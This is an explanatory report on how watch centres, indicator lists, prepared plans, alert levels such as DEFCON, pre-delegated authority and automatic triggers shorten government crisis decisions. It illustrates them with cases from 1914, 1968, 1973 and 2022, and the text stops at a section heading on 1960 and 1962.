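# Prepared responses, pre-delegated authority and automatic triggers as ways to shorten crisis decisions

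## What can be decided before a crisis

Prepared responses, pre-delegated authority and automatic triggers let a government make part of a crisis decision before the crisis comes. Armed forces keep plans on file for wars that may never happen. Presidents have told commanders in advance when they may fire without asking. Legislatures have passed laws that impose sanctions without a new vote if a foreign state takes a specified action. The main purpose is to shorten the time between when a government learns of a danger and when it acts.

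The interval between the first signs of a crisis and a government's response can run to weeks because several things must happen in between. Somebody has to notice the signs, enough people have to agree on what they mean, and the warning has to reach a leader and convince them. The government then needs a response to choose, an official with the legal authority to order it, and people who can carry it out. In the 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo, a Pentagon analyst with thirty years' experience, calls it an axiom that a warning is useless while only the analysts recognise it. The decision-maker has to know that a warning has been given and trust the people giving it enough to act. *Born to warn*, from KCSI, a centre for intelligence studies at King's College London, counts a conscious and informed decision to do nothing as a sufficient response.

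Researchers disagree somewhat about how to classify warning failures. The CIA's *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025), a book review, describes two types. In Type A, an intelligence service does not detect the threat or does not pass the warning on. In Type B, policymakers receive the warning and do not act. A remark attributed to Henry Kissinger fits Type B: "You warned me, but you did not convince me." The attacks of 11 September 2001 are harder to classify. According to Wirtz in *The key to intelligence success*, American analysts and police were aware of active Al-Qaeda cells inside the country and expected some kind of attack soon, but did not turn this into timely action. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) rates analysis, communication and political reception separately, each by degree. It applies this scheme to 23 public records on three episodes (COVID-19 in Britain, Russian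 interference in the 2016 American election, and the European Union before Russia annexed Crimea) and finds that performance often differed a good deal among the three dimensions. Ikani chose the episodes to illustrate the scheme, so they cannot show how often each of the three fails.

Much of the trouble seems to arise after detection, where better sensors would not help. Ikani (2026) examined NATO in the fall of Kabul, the invasion of Ukraine and the coup in Niger, and found that the decisive shortfall in all three was the alliance's failure to reconcile its members' differing views into a consensus it could act on. *Why correct intelligence often fails*, an article in the security trade publication The Cipher Brief, argues that in governments and large companies, no single office has the authority to turn a warning into prevention.

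### Five devices

A **watch centre** is a permanently staffed office that checks incoming reports against a list of indicators and raises the alarm. An indicator is an observable step that an adversary or a technology would probably take before the danger arrives. Grabo traces the lists to the late 1940s, when the Berlin blockade and other Cold War threats led analysts to write down the activities that might precede a war. When one of those activities occurs, analysts have an indication, which is a sign of danger but never proof of it. The field, indications and warning, takes its name from this. A watch centre settles beforehand what counts as warning and who hears it, but its officers do not decide what to do next.

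A **prepared option** is a response that officials work out before a crisis and that leaders may still choose or reject. Preparing it in advance shortens the search for a response once the crisis begins. Under the 2017 edition of the American military's manual *Joint Planning*, commanders write contingency plans for potential threats when no crisis is at hand, but even a complete plan can be carried out only when the president or the secretary of defence authorises it. Nuclear war plans are also prepared in advance. The Congressional Research Service (2018) describes a book of them in the case that a military aide keeps near the president, who could pick one or, time permitting, ask for an alternative.

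An **alert level** is a named stage of readiness. Declaring it triggers a fixed set of actions, so leaders make one decision instead of dozens. The best-known scale is the American DEFCON, short for defence condition. The Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition* lists its five stages, from 5 for normal peacetime readiness to 1 for maximum readiness.

Some bundles of prepared actions are more fixed than others. *Information Operations Condition* (Ralston, 1999), a memorandum from the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, set up five levels for responding to attacks on military computers. Each level included all the actions of the one below and added more. At the fourth level, for example, units might disconnect networks that their mission did not need. But the criteria for declaring a level were broad guidance without concrete thresholds, and the actions were normally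 recommendations unless the secretary of defence ordered them. The memorandum also distinguished a WATCHCON, or watch condition, which records how concerned the intelligence agencies are about a problem, from a DEFCON, which describes what forces must do to get ready. The agencies can therefore register greater concern without changing the readiness of forces.

**Pre-delegation** is authority that a superior gives a subordinate in advance, to act under stated conditions without asking again. It settles who may act, but it is uncomfortable because leaders authorise military action "without knowing exactly when and how it will be used," as a Carnegie Endowment chapter on cyber conflict puts it. The model case is President Eisenhower's advance authorisation for commanders to use nuclear weapons under specific emergency conditions. Burr (2001) published the instructions.

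Under pre-delegation, a commander may use authority that still comes from a president in office. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a historical study, distinguishes this from two arrangements that look similar: consultation, in which other people join the discussion, and succession, in which the authority passes to someone else because the president is incapacitated.

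An **automatic trigger** is a rule under which a stated event brings a stated response with no further choice, so the decision to act is made in advance. A fire sprinkler, for example, opens when the air around it reaches a set temperature, whether or not anyone wants it to. Delegation differs because it leaves a person to decide whether to act when the event occurs. An air-defence commander with delegated authority can look at the radar, doubt it, and hold fire.

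Laws rarely make a response fully automatic. Most require a determination, an official finding that the triggering event has occurred, and many include a waiver, a legal power to suspend the response. By delaying the determination or immediately signing the waiver, an official can restore the choice that the legislature meant to remove.

### Where sixty days go

An invented case shows the different delays that prepared responses, pre-delegated authority and automatic triggers are meant to shorten. A country buys most of its gas from a neighbour, whose state gas company also leases storage caverns in the country. One autumn the company stops refilling the caverns, as a first step towards cutting off supplies. Ten days pass before anyone in the capital notices. The energy, foreign and defence ministries then spend 15 days arguing over whether this is a price dispute or coercion. Officials take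 another 15 days to draft options for buying gas by ship, restarting coal plants and rationing gas to factories. Lawyers need 10 days to find a statute that lets a minister order a factory to use less gas. The cabinet takes 5 days to choose, and carrying out the order takes 5 more. The response takes effect on day 60, which is 15 days too late if the neighbour closes the pipeline on day 45.

If the country had a watch centre with cavern levels on its indicator list, it would notice a halt in refilling in 2 days. Ministries that had already discussed what a halt might mean would argue about it for 7 days instead of 15. With a response already drafted, officials would need only 2 days to update prices and quantities. Pre-delegation would remove the legal search, since the lawyers did that work when they wrote the delegation, and would let the energy minister decide in 1 day instead of the 5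 the cabinet would have needed.

Of the four devices, the alert level saves the least time on paper, cutting 2 of the 5 days of execution. It is useful mainly because declaring it has few drawbacks, so the minister can have coal plants staffed and gas tankers on option while the ministries are still arguing. With all four devices in place, the response takes effect on day 15.

An automatic trigger shortens the decision further. Suppose a law requires listed factories to cut their gas use by a fifth whenever a leaseholder stops refilling the caverns before they are full. Nobody then has to work out the neighbour's motives, update the options or choose among them. The energy regulator takes 2 days to certify that refilling has stopped, and the factories cut their use on day 7.

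| Step | Days with no preparation | Days with the first four devices | Days with an automatic trigger as well | What saves the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 10 | 2 | 2 | Watch centre |
| Agreeing what it means | 15 | 7 | 2 | Watch centre; automatic trigger |
| Drafting options | 15 | 2 | 0 | Prepared option; automatic trigger |
| Finding legal authority | 10 | 0 | 0 | Pre-delegation |
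| Choosing | 5 | 1 | 0 | Pre-delegation; automatic trigger |
| Executing | 5 | 3 | 3 | Alert level |
| Total | 60 | 15 | 7 | |

Preparation cannot remove the last seven days, because somebody still has to see the sign, an official has to certify that it is the event the law describes, and factories take time to turn down. No device can recover the time before the first visible sign either. The savings also assume that the danger looks roughly like the one the planners imagined. If the neighbour had kept the caverns full and blown up the pipeline, the watch officers would have been studying the wrong gauge and the law would never have applied.

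How much advance decisions matter depends on how early the warning comes. Grabo distinguishes strategic warning, which comes early enough for leaders to take countermeasures, from tactical warning, which comes when the attack is under way or the forces can no longer be recalled. Tactical warning leaves policymakers virtually no time to decide anything, so a government that gets only tactical warning can do little beyond what it has already decided.

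### False alarms and missed alarms

The automatic trigger saved eight days in the gas example, but it also removed time in which someone might have called the gas company and learned that a compressor had broken.

A false alarm means acting on a danger that does not exist, and a missed alarm means failing to act on a real one. Saving time can raise the risk of a false alarm, because officials would sometimes have found their mistake in the days saved. This risk increases less with the watch centre, which mostly cuts time when nobody was considering the decision, and most with the trigger, which saves time by removing the debate.

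Responding to a false alarm can cause harm as well as waste money. A large mobilisation may deter an adversary who has not yet decided to attack, as Grabo points out, but it may also provoke a pre-emptive strike. Ralston similarly cautioned commanders that overly aggressive countermeasures on computer networks degrade the defender's own systems and may cause some of the damage the attacker intended.

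False alarms also lead to missed alarms later. In the early months of the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed the attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. According to Grabo, the warnings that reached the Dutch and others were valid when the sources gave them, but each looked false once the date had passed. When the attack came on 10 May 1940, neither the French nor the Dutch had alerted their forces. A government whose rules required an expensive response to each of those warnings would have carried it out several times before it was needed, and would probably have repealed the rule.

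Acting on a warning can make sense before there is proof. Grabo thinks that a judgement in early December 1941 that there was even a 10% chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led the navy to disperse the fleet. Sending ships to sea for a week does far less harm than losing them at anchor. How likely a danger must be to justify acting depends on how much harm would come from responding to a false alarm and from ignoring a real threat.

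Artificial intelligence raises the same problem, with much less history to learn from. Langan-Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, argue that once a new technology has been released, it may be too late to shape its uses or prepare for the consequences, which makes strategic warning increasingly essential. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the American federal government could detect, prevent and respond to AI threats to national security. It suggested explicit plans for various threats, but left for later work the information the government would need, such as the locations of major data centres, and the capabilities it would need, such as shutting one down quickly.

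Time pressure is greatest with automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. The danger could grow faster during the weeks that ministries spend agreeing on what they are seeing. Could governments use advance commitments to close the gap between detecting fast AI progress, at home or in a rival state, and acting on it, without binding themselves to act on false alarms?

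## Watch centres and indicator lists

American watch centres grew out of a British checklist. In March 1948, after a communist coup in Prague, analysts in London and Washington began looking for signs that the Red Army would seize Berlin next. Sayle writes in *The Next War*, a history of early Cold War intelligence, that the British gave the Americans a list of things to look for in East Germany. The Americans drew up a much longer list of 112 indicators, which the British cut to 81. In a story that Sayle warns may be apocryphal, President Truman asked during the Berlin blockade who was keeping track of all these indications.

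At first, nobody in particular was responsible for following the indicators. The State Department suggested a joint committee in early 1949, but the CIA regarded the job as its own and resisted. Late that year the agencies agreed on a looser arrangement in which each would name two "Check List officers", who would follow the evidence on the listed indicators and meet informally. The army soon decided that this was not enough, and the State Department wanted people who would debate the reports as well as exchange them. Officials were still negotiating a charter for a Watch Committee when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By the end of the year the committee was formally responsible for alerting the government if the communist powers intended to start a war.

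Other commands also kept their own lists. In August 1953 Air Defense Command (1953), the headquarters responsible for defending the United States against bombers, complained to the committee's members that these efforts used different terms and often reached different results. An officer who moved to a new headquarters needed almost as long to learn its vocabulary as to learn a foreign language. The command proposed one master list, with each indicator assigned to the agency best able to judge it, and fast teletype lines between the agencies. The command would assess Soviet long-range bombers itself and receive the other agencies' judgements in return. Sayle recounts that a review committee visited the command's warning centre in Colorado and recommended a worldwide version. In 1954 the government set up the National Indications Center to support the Watch Committee.

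### Twenty-five people and a weekly report

Patton, in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, gives an insider's account of the centre. The centre's 25 staff were intelligence officers from the major agencies, mostly colonels and naval captains, and people who handled communications, graphics and administration. An intelligence officer was on duty at all hours. The Watch Committee consisted of more senior officers under the deputy director of central intelligence and answered to the US Intelligence Board, on which the agency heads sat.

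The committee worked to a weekly timetable. From Friday to Monday noon, the centre and the agencies sifted incoming reports. On Monday afternoon the centre sent out a draft agenda, and on Tuesday each agency held a "pre-watch" meeting to choose its evidence. The committee met for two or three hours on Wednesday morning and drafted its conclusions during the meeting. Members cleared them with the board that afternoon and sent them to officials around the world. Analysts checked a draft of the supporting evidence on Thursday, and it went out in a printed report on Friday.

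Patton admits that the procedure was ponderous, but it also served as practice. People who argued over minor points every week could settle an urgent one quickly, and a conclusion sometimes reached the White House less than an hour after the committee was called together.

### From a list to a judgement

The method starts with a list of the steps the Soviet Union would have to take before a major war. Patton sorted them into four stages. Long-range indicators were efforts to build particular military capabilities, which might never lead to war. Medium-range indicators were steps to ready the country or its forces in general. Short-range indicators were steps to alert and position forces for a specific attack, and immediate indicators came just before it. The later steps generally cost more and were harder to explain away.

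The list below puts some typical indicators in that order. Most come from Patton, Sayle, or *A Watchman for All Seasons*, an account of the work by Davis, another intelligence officer. The innocent explanations are illustrative.

| Observable step | Stage | Who might notice | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders extend runways at bomber bases | Long range | Analysts of aerial photographs | Modernisation |
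| The army recalls reservists | Medium range | Military attachés | A yearly exercise |
| Underground stations close and fire engines leave their usual posts | Medium range | Embassy staff on their daily rounds | Repairs, or a civil defence drill |
| Museums crate their art and send it out of the capital | Medium range | Embassy staff | Restoration work |
| Many submarines leave their normal areas at once | Short range | Naval intelligence | A fleet exercise |
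| A unit suspected of ferrying nuclear weapons starts flying | Short range or immediate | Radar and radio monitors | Routine transfers between depots |

Once the list existed, somebody had to look for each item. Patton planned separate lists for different kinds of source, including one of things that legal travellers on Soviet railways might see from a train window. Other lists named the bases and units where any activity would matter.

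Clerks at the centre then put each incoming item on its own card and filed it three ways, by subject, date and apparent target of an attack. Staff also entered summaries on long rolls of chart paper. They could then connect a report that had meant little in June with a related one that arrived in September.

Analysts can interpret a sighting only by comparing it with a record of normal activity, and what is normal changes. Davis points out that the Soviet navy had no year-round surface squadron in the Mediterranean before the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. A few years later the squadron was always there, and growing. An analyst who kept the old baseline would have been permanently alarmed, but updating it without question could mean missing a slow build-up. Davis was fairly calm about a single abnormal reading and worried when several appeared together.

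When a pattern did appear, the centre used the list to work out what to look for next and asked collectors in the field to check. Patton wanted the warnings to grow firmer as the answers came back. The first might convey only unease. The next would tell officials that war might be close if certain further steps followed. Only the last would state outright that an attack was coming.

### Why the indicators need interpretation

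Some people proposed a machine that would store weighted indications and give a "temperature" reading of the danger. Patton was wary because the reports were uncertain and the weights would be even more uncertain. Sayle found that State Department officials also feared a mechanical approach, and that one CIA official admired the air force's wall display of indicators but thought it "incipiently dangerous" on its own.

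The estimated chance of an attack can depend heavily on how much weight analysts give each indicator. Suppose they put the chance of an attack this month at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The army then recalls reservists, which they judge to be twice as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, multiplies the odds by two, giving 2 to 19, or about 10%. Next, blood supplies arrive near the border. If that is ten times as likely before an attack, the odds become 20 to 19, or 51%. A colleague who thinks that large exercises often include medical units might instead use a factor of two and reach 17% from the same evidence. The calculation also treats the two signs as independent, though a single large exercise could produce both.

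Grabo, who worked for the Watch Committee throughout its existence, thought that poor analysis caused more failures than poor collection. Extra facts did not necessarily help, and in a fast crisis they could overwhelm the analyst. A great many signs pointing the same way could even breed suspicion, because an enemy seeking surprise would be expected to hide them. The latest report was not always the most useful either. Most crises have roots going back weeks or months, and new signs often thin out just before an attack because the large, visible preparations are complete. A watch officer who sees only today's messages may think the lull means the danger has eased. Grabo therefore wanted some analysts to spend all their time studying indications in depth, with no daily briefings to prepare.

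Analysts also had to know what their own side was doing. A Soviet alert might be preparation for war or a response to an American manoeuvre they hadn't been told about. According to Sayle, CIA officials raised this problem within months of the 1954 reorganisation, and the dispute reached the president. The National Security Council agreed to give the committee information on significant American operations.

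Even when their judgement is sound, analysts have to persuade decision-makers. Grabo writes that intelligence services seldom deliver one decisive warning. They issue a series of reports that become firmer or vaguer as the evidence changes, and a busy official may not notice when the series has become a warning. She therefore insisted that decision-makers must know they have been warned. In a monograph proposing a theory of warning, Proctor (2024) likewise treats communication as one of warning's three core meanings, alongside a mission and a mindset.

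### Czechoslovakia, the October war and Ukraine

In the summer of 1968, Soviet leaders were trying to stop the liberal reforms in Czechoslovakia, and American analysts could see Soviet forces gathering. Radio Prague's *CIA clearly warned of Warsaw Pact invasion in 1968*, a report on about 500 released documents, describes a CIA warning on 2 August that an invasion could come two weeks later. The analysts' concern eased after Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders reached a shaky agreement, although the troops stayed where they were. On 20 August the CIA noticed that Soviet leaders had cut short their holidays for an emergency meeting, and linked the meeting to a probable invasion. President Johnson rejected that interpretation, and the tanks crossed the border that night.

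Davis offers the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia as a fair example of what strategic warning can achieve. That seems a little generous. Several weeks before the invasion, warning analysts correctly reported that Soviet forces were ready to intervene if the Kremlin thought it necessary, but they left open whether it would. Some analysts argued that Moscow would not want the world's condemnation. A firmer warning might have changed little anyway. Radio Prague's *The CIA and Czechoslovakia* describes American help for the reformers as out of the question, so an earlier warning would not have brought help sooner.

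In 1973 the agencies had detailed evidence and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Matthew Penney, a CIA historian, reviews the documents in the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013). In mid-September one intelligence report described Syrian troop movements towards the Golan Heights as preparations for war under the cover of training. Another, on 29 September, described a Syrian plan to attack with at least four divisions along an 80-kilometre front. A CIA briefing quoted by Tablet, an online magazine, described the exercises in Egypt as larger and more realistic than earlier ones, but not as preparations for an offensive.

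The Watch Report of 4 October 1973 said that war was not expected, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*. The CIA was sceptical when an intern briefed it on her own conclusions that day. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The Watch Committee met in special session at nine that morning to consider the fighting, and still found "no hard evidence" of a major, coordinated offensive (Watch Committee, 1973). Its members thought that each side had been reacting to threats it saw in the other. They had been told to watch for this kind of spiral, in which defensive moves look like preparations for war, and they mistakenly saw one here.

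Penney gives several reasons for the mistake. The Americans assumed that Israel would know if an attack was coming. President Sadat of Egypt had repeatedly threatened war over the previous two years, and troops had exercised near the Suez Canal before. Analysts also reasoned that the Arab states would not start a war they expected to lose. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) quotes a CIA memorandum that gave a Syrian attempt to retake the Golan "no hope of success". But a national estimate in May had already explained that if Egypt attacked, it would do so despite the military consequences. Sadat could lose the battle and still force the great powers to negotiate.

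Without an earlier warning, Washington tried to prevent the war only at the last moment. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's published telephone transcripts show that he called Soviet, Israeli and Egyptian representatives on the morning of 6 October, after Israel passed on a warning that an attack was imminent, but it was too late to stop it. The official post-mortem called the evidence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate". The American alert to DEFCON 3 on 25 October concerned a later danger, Soviet intervention. By March 1975, when the CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975) discussed replacing the old arrangements, several studies had criticised the committee and its centre. The government abolished the committee that year, and responsibility for national warning eventually passed to a single senior officer.

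American analysts did better before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia had massed troops near the border in spring 2021 and then withdrawn many of them, so the build-up that autumn could easily have looked like another bluff. In December The Washington Post published details of an American assessment that Moscow was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In late January Reuters reported that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border, an unlikely step for a bluff. On 18 February, six days before the attack, President Biden said he was convinced that President Putin had decided to invade.

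Washington used the time to share intelligence with allies, publish some of it, warn Moscow privately, and prepare sanctions and military deployments. Not everyone believed the warning. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later told Le Monde that French services had thought the cost of conquering Ukraine would deter Russia. Much the same argument had misled the Americans in 1973. Ukraine's government, which worried about panic and its economy, declared general mobilisation only on the day of the invasion. American officials predicted the attack correctly but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

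On the three dimensions that Ikani rates separately, the main weakness in 1968 was political reception, in 1973 it was analysis, and in 2022 it was reception by some of the governments that Washington warned. Somebody had seen the build-up in all three cases, so a longer indicator list would probably have made little difference.

### WATCHCON in Korea

Phrases such as "militarily prepared to intervene" leave officials guessing how worried the analysts are. In Korea, the American and South Korean commands use a numbered scale, WATCHCON, on which lower numbers mean greater concern. At level 3 there are signs of a significant threat, at level 2 the threat is serious enough to need much closer surveillance, and at level 1 an attack appears imminent.

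On 28 May 2009, three days after North Korea tested a nuclear device, the commands moved from level 3 to level 2 and assigned more analysts and surveillance aircraft to the North. They kept the DEFCON level unchanged so they could watch more closely without sending troops to their positions, which would have cost more and might have alarmed Pyongyang. Patton had wanted a similar phased intelligence alert for Washington, which would bring in extra staff and start prepared collection plans.

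A number is quick to pass on and easy to compare with last week's, but it leaves out the evidence behind it and may change late. In March 2010 a torpedo sank the South Korean corvette Cheonan and killed 46 sailors. The commands did not go to level 2 until May, after investigators had blamed the North. Such a scale measures how worried the analysts are, so it will not reflect a danger they have missed.

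### Deception, alarm fatigue and the last war

An enemy who knows which indicators are being watched can try to mislead the watchers. Armies often hide preparations inside an exercise, as Egypt and Syria did in 1973. Patton's answer was to treat every exercise as a possible deployment or rehearsal, and to give extra weight to steps that a country would take only if it had decided to fight. Watching many fields at once also helps, because an army that stages a convincing drill may forget to disguise what its hospitals are doing. But more sources would not have solved the problem in the 1973 case, because intelligence reports had described the disguise and the analysts still preferred the harmless explanation.

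The opposite danger is that repeated false alarms lead readers to discount later warnings. Davis recalls that analysts gave repeated warnings about North Korea in the year before June 1950, and that every earlier bout of activity near the border had turned out to be preparation for manoeuvres. In the autumn of 1969, American analysts predicted a North Vietnamese offensive in Laos for eight weeks running. They dropped the prediction because readers had begun to question it, and the offensive came the following February.

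Patton thought that joint review limited false alarms because a nervous analyst first had to convince colleagues from other agencies. Experienced analysts also learned to say that an attack was likely without saying when, because an army that is ready to move can easily change the date. This protects the analysts' credibility, but a government told that an attack is probable at some point this winter has to stay ready all winter.

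Indicator lists also go out of date. They suited an enemy that had to mobilise armies in the open. By the end of 1953, Sayle writes, senior CIA officials feared that the Watch Committee was neglecting political and economic aggression. Missiles were a harder problem. According to a 1954 estimate, there would be between 30 days' and six months' warning of a full-scale Soviet attack if the Soviet Union mobilised first. The same estimate said that by 1957 there might be only a few hours' warning, or no specific warning except from radar.

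Patton conceded that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory indicator list for missiles. Analysts hoped to write one after they had learned from more experience with America's own missiles what preparations to fire looked like. That is a sensible way to approach any new technology, including a rival's AI project, but it works only if the preparations produce visible signs. Davis accepted that a surprise attack with missiles alone might give almost none.

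### Does a watch centre speed up the decision?

A watch centre shortens detection and can also shorten the next two steps. It gives the warning a route that people already use. In 1953 a Canadian official, Ivor Bowen, argued for routine intelligence exchanges with Washington because in a real crisis the Americans might be too busy to remember Canada. Agencies that have argued over the same indicators for months also need less time to agree on what a new one means. That was how the Watch Committee could get a conclusion to the White House within an hour. A fast conclusion could still be wrong, as it was at the special session of 6 October 1973.

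Watch officers have no authority to choose a response, so a clear warning doesn't ensure a timely one. Davis gives the extreme example of Clark Field in the Philippines, where Japanese aircraft caught American planes parked wing-tip to wing-tip about nine hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began. By then it was obvious, without any indicator list, that the war had started. An earlier warning gives leaders more time to decide, but they may use it to wait for better evidence, particularly when every available response has serious drawbacks. Washington had several months of warning in the winter of 2021–22, and what it could do in that time depended a good deal on how much of its response was ready.

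## Prepared plans and alert levels

Before 1914, British officials tried to write down everything the government would have to do if war came. From 1911 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated defence policy for the cabinet, asked each department what action it would take, who would order it and in what words. Adrian Grant Duff, an army officer on the committee's staff, compiled the answers into a War Book with a chapter for each department. Clerks kept the telegrams drafted and addressed, and printers kept royal proclamations set in type.

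The War Book had a "precautionary stage" for a period of strained relations, when war was possible but nobody had decided on it, and then a war stage. On 29 July 1914, the day after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, the cabinet could not agree whether Britain should fight for France or Belgium, but it agreed to start the precautionary stage. The telegrams went out that afternoon. The message to the dominions and colonies was only a few words long, because their governments already held the defence schemes it referred to. Troops moved to guard the ports, and censors got ready to take over the cable offices. The war telegrams followed at 11 p.m. on 4 August, when Britain's ultimatum to Germany expired.

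The precautionary stage was in effect an alert level. It suited a divided cabinet, since ministers who opposed the war could still accept guards at the docks. Larger questions were still open on 5 August, when ministers and generals argued about whether to send the army to Maubeuge, Amiens or Antwerp, and the next day the cabinet held back two of the six infantry divisions. The army went to Maubeuge, for which the general staff had already worked out its railway timetables.

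### Mobilisation in 1914

On the continent, far more depended on the timetables. To mobilise, an army called up its reservists, equipped them and carried them to the frontier by train, on schedules that staff officers revised every year. German planners expected to fight France and Russia together, and they meant to defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still bringing its army forward. To get their own armies through Belgium, they had to seize the fortress of Liège within days. Germany therefore had to invade Belgium almost as soon as it mobilised, whereas Russia or France could mobilise and then wait behind the border.

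Russian ministers at first favoured mobilising only the four military districts they needed against Austria-Hungary, as a warning that would not threaten Germany. The general staff had no workable plan for this and feared that improvising one would wreck a general mobilisation later. The tsar approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and approved it again the next afternoon. Germany demanded on 31 July that Russia stop, and declared war on Russia on 1 August.

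In *War by Timetable* (1969), A. J. P. Taylor blamed mobilization plans for the First World War. He argued that no government had set out to start a general war, and that each expected its preparations to deter the others. In his account, staff officers had built the schedules for speed, which left statesmen no time to negotiate and no way to stop halfway. On the evening of 1 August 1914, the Kaiser asked General Moltke to turn the whole army east because he wrongly believed that Britain might stay neutral and keep France out. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men.

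Marc Trachtenberg argued in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990–91) that the plans had not taken the decision out of the leaders' hands, because the leaders knew what mobilisation would lead to. On 29 July the German ambassador warned the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, that further Russian measures would force Germany to mobilise and that war would then be almost impossible to prevent. Sazonov knew this risk when he pressed the tsar for general mobilisation the next day, but he had concluded that war was coming and did not want Russia to enter it unprepared.

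Trachtenberg seems to have the better evidence about what the leaders understood. But a leader who understands the plans can still choose only from those that exist. The tsar wanted a smaller step, but his staff had not prepared one. In 1913 the German staff had stopped updating its plan for a main offensive in the east. After the war Hermann von Staab, who had served in the army's railway section, published schedules meant to show that he could have sent four of the seven German armies east by mid-August. He may have been right, but nobody could have checked this on the night of 1 August.

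### The Tiger Team and the sanctions of 2022

In November 2021, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, asked Alexander Bick of the National Security Council staff to lead the planning for a Russian invasion. The Washington Post reporters Nakashima and Parker described the work in *Inside the White House preparations for a Russian invasion* (2022), published ten days before the attack. Bick's "Tiger Team" drew officials from the departments of state, defence, energy, homeland security and the treasury, and from the foreign aid agency. They planned for cases ranging from a limited seizure of territory to an assault on Kyiv, and wrote a playbook of responses for the first two weeks. Officials rehearsed it in two tabletop exercises of several hours each, one with cabinet members.

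American, British and European officials were preparing sanctions over the same months. A smaller test came on 21 February, when Russia recognised two separatist regions of Ukraine as independent and President Biden banned American trade with those regions the same day. The full invasion began on 24 February. The last column of the table below is a rough judgement.

| Days after the invasion | Measure | Agreement beforehand |
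|---|---|---|
| 0 | The United States restricts the largest Russian banks and exports of advanced technology | Largely settled |
| 1 | The European Union, Britain and the United States sanction President Putin personally | Discussed in public |
| 2 | Allied leaders agree to block the central bank's reserves and cut some banks off from SWIFT, the payment messaging network | Discussed, but disputed |
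| 4 | The central bank measures take legal effect | Disputed until day 2 |
| 12 | The United States bans Russian oil | Left out of the early packages |
| 16 | Seven banks lose access to SWIFT | Disputed until day 2 |
| 43 | The European Union adopts a ban on Russian coal | No agreement |
| 99 | The European Union adopts a ban on most Russian oil | No agreement |
| 284 | The European ban on seaborne crude takes effect | No agreement |

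Preparation saved the most time where governments had already agreed. Lawyers could have drafted an oil embargo in January as easily as a ban on microchips, but several European countries depended on Russian fuel and were unwilling to promise an embargo.

Advance planning only partly explains the central bank measures, which leaders settled over a weekend. The measures immobilised roughly $300 billion in reserves, more than those ready on the first day had affected. Pop, Fleming and Politi recount in the Financial Times article *Weaponisation of finance* (2022) that Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, was still going over the details on the Saturday. Mario Draghi, the Italian prime minister and a former central banker, helped settle the matter by telephone. Months of daily contact among the officials and the shock of the invasion, which no exercise could reproduce, probably made such a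 quick decision possible.

The threat of sanctions did not stop the attack. Because Kyiv held out, the useful measures were those that would still matter in a year.

NATO activated its defence plans for eastern Europe for the first time on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Its planners had written them after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Activation gave General Tod Wolters, the alliance's supreme commander in Europe, more authority to move forces where he judged they were needed, within limits that the members had already approved. He did not have to seek approval for every deployment from the North Atlantic Council, where all the members must agree. The next day, the alliance announced that it was deploying parts of its Response Force for collective defence for the first time. French and Belgian troops began reaching Romania within days.

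Wolters had no authority to attack Russia, and each government still decided which of its troops to hand over. Ikani found that the members had struggled to reconcile their views during the months of warning. They then took a few hours to activate the plans. Agreeing was much easier once Russian missiles were landing, and the plans could not have brought about that agreement sooner.

### How DEFCON works

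Before 1959 each American military command had its own scale of readiness, which risked great confusion in an emergency, according to a history by NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command. Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* traces the change to a single scale to an exercise called Top Hand, in which the commands got their messages mixed up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved the uniform DEFCON scale on 25 August 1959, and it came into force on 1 November. NORAD, which also answered to Canada, kept its old regulation for a time and converted its levels to the new scale, with its conditions 1 and 2 both counting as DEFCON 3.

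The US president and the secretary of defence can order a change in alert level through the Joint Chiefs, for all forces or for one region or service. Senior commanders can also raise the level for their own forces. Canada and the United States agreed in October 1959 to consult each other before raising NORAD's readiness in a period of political tension. Smithsonian magazine counts at least a dozen local alerts since 1959 and only four worldwide ones.

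A declassified checklist from September 1964 shows what the numbered alert levels meant for one unit, the 55th Strategic Reconnaissance Wing in Kansas. The wing flew aircraft that recorded enemy radar signals and also had nine Atlas nuclear missiles. It belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. The National Security Archive's *How the Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War* (2019) sets out the steps. The exercise names below come from the air-defence history.

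| Level | Exercise name | What SAC units did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fade Out | Kept to normal peacetime routine |
| 4 | Double Take | Stepped up intelligence and security; SAC's usual level for many years |
| 3 | Round House | Assembled the battle staff, got ready to disperse aircraft, kept flights within four hours of base, worked round the clock to put more missiles on alert, and launched airborne command posts |
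| 2 | Fast Pace | Recalled everyone from leave, readied every bomber and missile, stopped most other flying, and gave crews their routes and targets |
| 1 | Cocked Pistol | Sent crews to start their engines, then shut them down and wait in the aircraft for as long as necessary |

Coded "Blue Dot" messages ordered preparations such as a change of DEFCON, and coded "Red Dot" messages ordered the force to launch. *How the Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War* also explains that bombers launched under the early Red Dot orders could fly only to a holding point, where they had to wait for a further message. Raising the DEFCON therefore brought the force closer to using nuclear weapons without giving anyone permission to use them.

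### May 1960 and October 1962

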